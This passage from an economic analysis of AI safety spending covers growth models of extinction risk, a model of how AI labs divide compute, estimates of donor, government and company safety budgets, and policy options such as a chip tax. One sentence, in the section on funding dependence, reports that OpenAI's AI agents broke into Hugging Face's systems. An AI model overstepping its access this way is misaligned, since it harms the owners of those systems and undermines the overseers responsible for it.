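| Twenty centuries | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| For ever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the hypothesis as a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1% a century. If the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century, those limits are far too loose, because humanity would have almost no chance of surviving 50 centuries.

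Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve is a reason to expect the risk to fall, and according to the *Summary*, Thorstad considers it the best argument for the hypothesis. He objects that consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas the most worrying real risks plausibly come from technology. A society could choose to consume less and still have the knowledge to build a deadly virus. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review of the 2020 model, also found strong objections and advised readers not to change their views much because of the model.

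Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids the criticism, and it does. In this model, the hazard rises with technology even if consumption does not, and it falls only because people make sacrifices for safety. The danger can also last a long time. In their numerical path, the risk is about 14% in the first century and 9% in the second, and it stays above 1% a century for more than 600 years. Humanity still has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, because the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

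The newer model still assumes that people can bring the risk as close to zero as they like if they sacrifice enough. In Jones's terms, the mitigable fraction of the risk (φ) is 1, whereas his baseline is 0.5. If a 1% risk recurs every decade and half of it cannot be mitigated, humanity has at most about a 61% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting ten thousand, however much it spends. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies as a doubt about whether safety measures can remove nearly all the danger, which cannot be resolved with a growth model.

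Uncertainty about the future weakens the objection. Someone who gives the most favourable case in the table only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk for ever, should value the cut at about two centuries. That is twenty times its value if the 20% risk were certain to last for ever. *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses similar reasoning about the size of the constant risk. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If we take Ng's figure as 0.01%, humanity's expected future is 10,000 years on his estimate and 1,000 on Stern's. If the two estimates are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

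This dispute is about how much a longtermist should spend. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner discounts the future at 2% a year and still raises the safety share, and recurring risk barely changes how much Jones's selfish agent spends. The case for a budget that protects people alive today doesn't depend on the time of perils hypothesis.

### Why an AI lab should start early

In Gan's model of a single AI lab, by contrast, the safety share is highest at the start of the 18-month takeoff and then declines. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Early safety work paid for by customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk scenario.

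These are scenario results built on assumed risks, so the reasons for starting early are more informative than the percentages.

Because safety knowledge accumulates, each month of work at the 5% share reduces all the remaining danger by about 8%. Knowledge gained in the first month therefore protects the whole takeoff, and this protection shrinks to almost nothing for knowledge gained in the last month. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of capability development, which the lab goes through in roughly the last three months because research keeps accelerating.

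Customers also lose more when safety work is done later. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so a 5% share takes four times as many chips after a year as at the start. The extra chips produce no more learning, because in this model learning depends on safety's share of the computing power. Better models also make each chip more useful to customers. As a result, customers lose about 2.7 times as much from giving up one percentage point of the lab's computing power after a year as they do on the first day.

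In the growth models, waiting makes safety spending less of a sacrifice because richer people hardly miss the extra consumption. Gan's regulator doesn't have this reason to wait, because lost services count the same in the budget at every date, apart from a small discount. The danger also ends with the takeoff, so safety work done afterwards is too late. Both kinds of model can be right about their own timescales, since a society might devote more to safety with each generation and still want most of the work on a particular AI system done early.

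Gan disagrees more directly with Trammell and Aschenbrenner about speed. In Gan's model, slowing capability research lengthens the exposure to state risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. This is the unbalanced case in which their argument for acceleration can fail. Halving the share of computing power used for capability research would delay the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months, because the lab's stock of chips is growing so fast.

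Whether to take computing power for extra safety work from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers can use after the takeoff ends. If they can use all the computing power that research no longer needs, delaying the end of the takeoff means losing valuable services. Taking computing power from customers then removes about a third more risk per unit of lost services than taking it from research. If customers can't use the freed computing power, delay loses little, and taking it from research removes more risk per unit of lost services. The better source changes when customers' share of computing power after the takeoff is about 64%.

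The best source of computing power for safety work also depends on how the lab divides its computing power at the start. Once capability research takes more than about 64%, cutting that research sacrifices less than cutting service to customers, even if customers can use every freed chip. Gan reports that in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, a lab should make room for more safety work mainly by slowing its own capability research, an option that a model with only consumption and safety can't represent.

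## What is spent now and what the gap means

Governments can use growth models to set a target for safety spending, but nobody publishes a full account of what the world already spends. Donors report their grants, governments announce budgets that may cover several years, and most AI companies disclose no safety budget. The annual total could be from $0.6 billion to about $12 billion, depending mostly on what is counted as safety spending.

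### Governments and donors

Spending by donors is the best documented. The entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders, add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. More than half of each year's total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave $400 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026.

The 2026 figure includes some bold extrapolation. The bulletin projects $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, because the total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025, but the bulletin projects $250 million from it in 2026. This is a guess based on the $130 million in grants the foundation has announced and its plan to give $1 billion to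 all causes. The foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effect on young people, so only part of the money would go towards preventing extinction.

Adding research groups' budgets to these figures would count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, announces one safety group's funding commitments for 2025. The supporters it names include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which are already in the bulletin.

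The figures for government spending are much less reliable. An online reference page, *Safety Research & Resources*, lists $10 million for the US AI safety institute, $100 million for the British one, $50 million for the Canadian one and at least €100 million for implementing the European Union's AI Act. It gives each programme's starting year but not how many years the money covers. If all four are annual budgets, they total about $275 million a year. If the three institutes' money covers five years, and the AI Act is left out because it deals mostly with other harms, the total is only $32 million a year.

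Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* puts federal obligations on AI contracts at $7.2 billion in the 2026 budget, 720 times the listed funding for the US safety institute.

### What AI companies disclose

*Safety Research & Resources* lists the spending of company safety teams as undisclosed. Anthropic has since published something close to a spending figure. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how they allocate computing power, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to Gan, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety, an estimate based on best-effort labels for a single week.

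Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what the 6% is in dollars. Gan reports that the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. At least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or $1 billion a year. Some of it went to free users and internal work, so the true figure is probably lower.

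Companies also support outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023, had a little over $10 million in total when the Frontier Model Forum published *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some support never appears in a budget. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it access to their models and free usage (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

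Outsiders have tried to estimate the companies' effort from what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of research outputs into safety, capabilities and other work. This method can't measure spending, because a short paper and a huge experiment each count as one title. According to the analysis, Google DeepMind also shouldn't be compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a paper index includes more routine work than the front page of a company website.

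### Three totals

The low total in the table below includes only what donors gave in 2025 and the three government institutes' money spread over five years. The middle total includes donors' expected giving for 2026, all the government figures counted as annual, and Anthropic's $1 billion. The high total is based on the assumption that five companies each spend as much on safety computing as Anthropic, and the same amount again on salaries and other costs. That assumption is generous, and the other four companies have disclosed nothing that supports it.

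The investment figures come from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), which forecasts $581 billion of AI investment in the United States, or 1.8% of GDP, and about $1 trillion worldwide, or 0.9% of world GDP. Goldman Sachs starts from the more familiar figure of roughly $800 billion, which is what the largest US cloud companies plan to invest. It subtracts what those companies invested in 2022, before the AI boom, and their projects abroad, then adds investment by private and foreign companies. Two cross-checks, one from company profits and one from official investment and trade data, give nearly the same totals.

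| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending a year | $0.6 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Share of US GDP | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Share of world GDP | 0.0005% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 1% of US GDP ($310 billion), as a multiple | 530 | 100 | 26 |
| $100 billion, as a multiple | 170 | 33 | 8 |
| US AI investment ($581 billion), as a multiple | 1,000 | 190 | 48 |

Jones calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, straightforward to justify. Even this smaller budget is eight times the high estimate of total current spending.

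Spending 1% of GDP on safety would amount to 53 cents for every dollar of AI investment in the United States, and spending the $100 billion would amount to 17 cents. Current spending is 2 cents by the high total and a tenth of a cent by the low total. Much of the investment pays for data centres that serve customers, so these aren't ratios of safety research to capability research.

Older figures exaggerate the gap. *Safety Research & Resources* estimates global spending on safety research at $250 million to $400 million and puts the ratio of capability spending to safety spending at 10,000 to 1. Coefficient Giving alone now spends as much as the top of that range. With $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would imply only $100 million of safety spending.

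Donors' spending is also growing faster than AI investment. It will probably roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, while Goldman Sachs expects US AI investment to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

### Work that is hard to count

Some safety work also improves the product. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less dangerous and easier to sell. In Jones's growth model, safety spending is consumption that people give up, so work that pays for itself through sales doesn't count as spending and instead lowers the unmitigated risk. But adding up safety teams' salaries would include this work, so a company could report a large safety budget without giving anything up.

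Security spending raises a similar problem. A company protects its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, partly to keep trade secrets from competitors. The same protection keeps a dangerous system away from criminals and hostile governments. Only the security that the company wouldn't buy for commercial reasons belongs in the mitigation share, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that is.

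The overlap between safety and capability also makes rules harder to write. In Gan's model of an AI lab, committing to one rule in advance carries a penalty of up to 5.9 percentage points. The penalty disappears if the regulator learns whether safety work also advances capability, but learning whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce it.

Auditors could measure part of this. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of computing power and publish the split between capability research and everything else. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to police their example slowdown, in which capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. It would be much less useful for checking whether a company had raised its safety share from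 6% to 8%.

Companies also give something up when they delay a release for safety reasons. Gan notes that Anthropic's registration statement for its stock-market listing describes postponing some models and limiting access to others so that safety measures could keep up.

None of the three totals includes the cost of such delays. If a new model would raise US output by 0.1%, releasing it a month late would cost $2.6 billion, more than the $1.8 billion donors expect to give in all of 2026. The loss from a typical delay may be much smaller, because customers can keep using the existing models.

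Jones's Covid-19 figure, 4% of GDP, measures lost output, so a comparable figure for AI would include the output lost to these delays. Those losses could add up quickly if AI speeds up growth. If AI is about to add one percentage point a year to US growth, a one-year delay leaves GDP about 1% lower in every following year. That loss alone would match the share of GDP Jones recommends spending on mitigation. His share doesn't include it because he assumes that spending on safety doesn't slow AI down.

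### Who gains from a dollar of safety

We would expect low spending even if safety research were excellent value, because whoever pays for it receives little of the benefit. At Jones's value of life, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $380 billion to the United States. If an AI company's 10,000 employees and owners value their own lives at $10 million each, the same cut is worth $10 million to them. They would turn down a $1 billion programme that achieved it, although the country would gain 380 times the cost.

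Companies have other reasons to spend, such as customers who want reliable products and regulators who might otherwise step in. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a strong reason to prevent ordinary accidents but a weak one to prevent extinction, because no one would be alive to sue them.

Competition weakens the incentive further. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. Two months later, according to Chan and Huamani, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's registration statement as saying that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

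This could be hypocrisy, but a company that sincerely wanted a rule for everyone would behave the same way. Jones adds in his interview with Gilson that each lab can also be tempted to stay in the race by telling itself that it may be "safer than the other people".

Countries face the same problem. The United States produces about 28% of world output, so if people elsewhere value their lives at the same multiple of their consumption as Americans do, a cut in risk is worth about 3.5 times as much to the world as to the United States. The table applies this to Jones's baseline, counting all ten years of cost, and shows how much the first dollar spent on safety benefits whoever is deciding.

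| Cost of removing half the mitigable risk | United States alone | World acting together |
|---|---|---|
| One year of US GDP | $0.42 | $1.50 |
| One year of world GDP | $0.12 | $0.42 |

If removing half the mitigable risk costs a year of US GDP, the United States should spend nothing if it acts alone, but the world acting together should spend about 1.5% of its GDP, or $1.7 trillion, each year. If every country paid in proportion to its GDP, the American share would be about $470 billion a year. The inputs are otherwise the same in both cases, so a government may be spending little only because it can't count on the others to contribute.

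If the job costs a year of world GDP, the first dollar spent loses money even for the world as a whole. The first row is the more natural reading for safety research, because Jones calibrates his model to the United States and the research costs roughly the same however many countries pay for it. The second row may fit inspections and enforcement better, since they have to cover every country.

This reasoning also implies that smaller countries would spend the least. But the British institute's listed funding is ten times that of the American one, so the British government must either give some weight to lives abroad or have other reasons for paying.

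Jones tells Gilson that nuclear weapons offer a precedent for controlling advanced AI through international agreements and institutions. But the comparison may fail, and he asks whether anyone could prevent disaster if eight billion people had access to the red button. Nuclear treaties had to bind only a few governments, and an AI agreement would likewise be easiest to reach while only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems.

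### How fast the field can grow

A sudden increase to $100 billion a year would overwhelm the organisations that now fund AI safety. The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* employ the equivalent of about 109 full-time people on AI safety, or one for every $16 million they expect to give in 2026. At that rate, giving out $100 billion would take about 6,000 grantmakers, and $310 billion would take about 19,000. A government could award much larger contracts, but it would still need people who can judge proposals well.

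The funders are already short of people. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to handle the $250 million it is expected to give, according to the bulletin. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders as well as projects, and its *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start ambitious organisations to work on unsolved problems "that no one owns". A funder with $1 billion a year would have less need to advertise for founders if enough capable people were running such organisations.

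If donors' giving kept growing as fast as it is expected to grow in 2026, it would pass $100 billion in about three and a half years. Starting slowly would do little harm in Jones's model, because a dollar buys as much safety in the last year as in the first. It would do more harm if safety knowledge takes time to build up, as in Gan's model.

Donors are unlikely to reach that level on their own. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and it covers giving to every cause. If a tenth of that money went to AI safety, the field would receive $4 billion a year, which is more than the middle total but only 4% of $100 billion.

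Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from a larger estimate of potential giving, $37 billion to $100 billion a year from about $370 billion of assets. He then asks how much would be left for AI safety after allowing for shares that donors can't yet sell, how fast they give, and the other causes they support. He treats how much money the field could use effectively as a separate question, and that amount may well be the tighter limit.

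Much of this money depends on the success of the companies it is meant to help oversee. Stan reports that OpenAI brought in two outside groups after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and that one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that several large donors and the companies' employees hold much of their wealth in AI.

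A commenter on Chen's questions suggests that such a crash might matter less because funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is plausible if the crash comes from disappointing technology, but if it comes from a price war or a government crackdown on one company, the danger could remain while the money disappears.

AI companies can expand safety work much faster than donors can, because they already have the chips. Anthropic could more than double its safety computing by moving another 7% of its research computing to it, though it would still need good experiments to run and people able to judge the results. Gan's model suggests that the first increases reduce risk the most. Giving up 11.5% of customer services for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Giving up three times as much lowers it to 36%, and six times as much lowers it only to 30%.

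### Whether the gap shows underspending

Economists who have modelled AI risk mostly think the gap means too little is being spent. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and Growiec and Prettner agree. But the gap depends on the recommended amount, so it is strong evidence of underspending only if that recommendation is well supported.

We can judge whether the next few billion dollars would be worth spending without knowing the best total. Doubling current spending, using the middle estimate, would cost another $3 billion a year. At Jones's value of life, one such payment is worthwhile for the United States if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.00008 percentage points, or a little less than one in a million. That is a small reduction, but at Jones's baseline effectiveness, $3 billion buys only 42% of it. At the effectiveness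 Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume for their own package, the same money would buy more than nine times the required reduction.

Current spending is also below most of the budgets calculated by correcting Jones's equation and trying other assumptions about effectiveness. If the first dollars do the most good, the best budget is 0.34% of GDP a year, more than eight times the high total. Published guesses at the cost of reducing risk give best budgets from 0.004% to 1.4% of GDP. Only the bottom of that range, $1.3 billion a year, is below the middle total. That figure assumes safety research is so cheap and effective that a small field can achieve nearly all the risk reduction money can buy.

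The field could also be about the right size because more spending would achieve little. The mitigable fraction (φ) may be low because the danger comes from developers who ignore safety research, in which case another billion dollars of research wouldn't protect anyone from them. Or effectiveness (ξ) may be low because researchers don't know which experiments would help. In either case, enforceable rules might do more than a large budget, and a country could have a good safety policy while spending far less than 1% of GDP.

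Low spending isn't evidence that either value is low. Donors and companies would underfund safety whether it worked well or badly, since most of the benefit goes to other people. The rapid growth in giving is slightly better evidence, because the funders who know the field best are giving more. But they have much more money to give than they did a year ago, so the increase may be due more to AI share prices than to the quality of the projects.

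### A tax on chips or a share of research

Jones ends his August 2025 slides by asking how to make AI labs take account of the risk they impose on everyone else, and whether governments should tax GPUs and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax would solve part of the incentive problem because every company would pay it, so none would fall behind its competitors by contributing.

The tax rate would have to be high. Suppose chips make up 60% of US AI investment, or about $350 billion a year, and buyers keep their total spending on chips constant when the price rises. Demand for AI services behaves roughly this way in the short run, according to a study that Gan cites. A 40% tax would then raise $100 billion a year and cut the number of chips sold by 29%. Raising 1% of GDP, or about $310 billion, would take a tax of about 800% and cut sales by almost nine-tenths. A chip tax could pay for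 Jones's more modest budget, but hardly for 1% of GDP.

A 29% cut in chip sales would also slow AI development, which may reduce the danger but would give up some of the benefits. If only the United States imposed the tax, companies could build more data centres abroad, where Goldman Sachs estimates that about 40% of AI investment already goes. A flat tax would make safety research more expensive too, because that research uses the same chips. A government could refund the tax on chips used for safety research, but companies would then have a reason to label as much of their research as possible "safety".

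A 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its research computing from 6% to 33%, or from about $1 billion to $5.4 billion a year. Five companies of that size would spend $27 billion a year on safety computing, or about 0.09% of US GDP. That would be a large increase but still well below $100 billion. A third of research budgets would reach $310 billion only if companies spent $930 billion a year on AI research, far more than all current AI investment in the United States.

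A share of research budgets grows with the technology, unlike a fixed sum. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power for work on controlling superintelligent AI. It was 20% of what the company had secured by then, and OpenAI planned to use it over four years. If a company's computing power grows fourfold each year, 20% of the original amount is 1.25% of the total two years later.

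Neither proposal has become policy. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee check the controls. As Gan points out, the accord doesn't specify how much computing power should go to safety research, or whether it should come from customers or from capability research.
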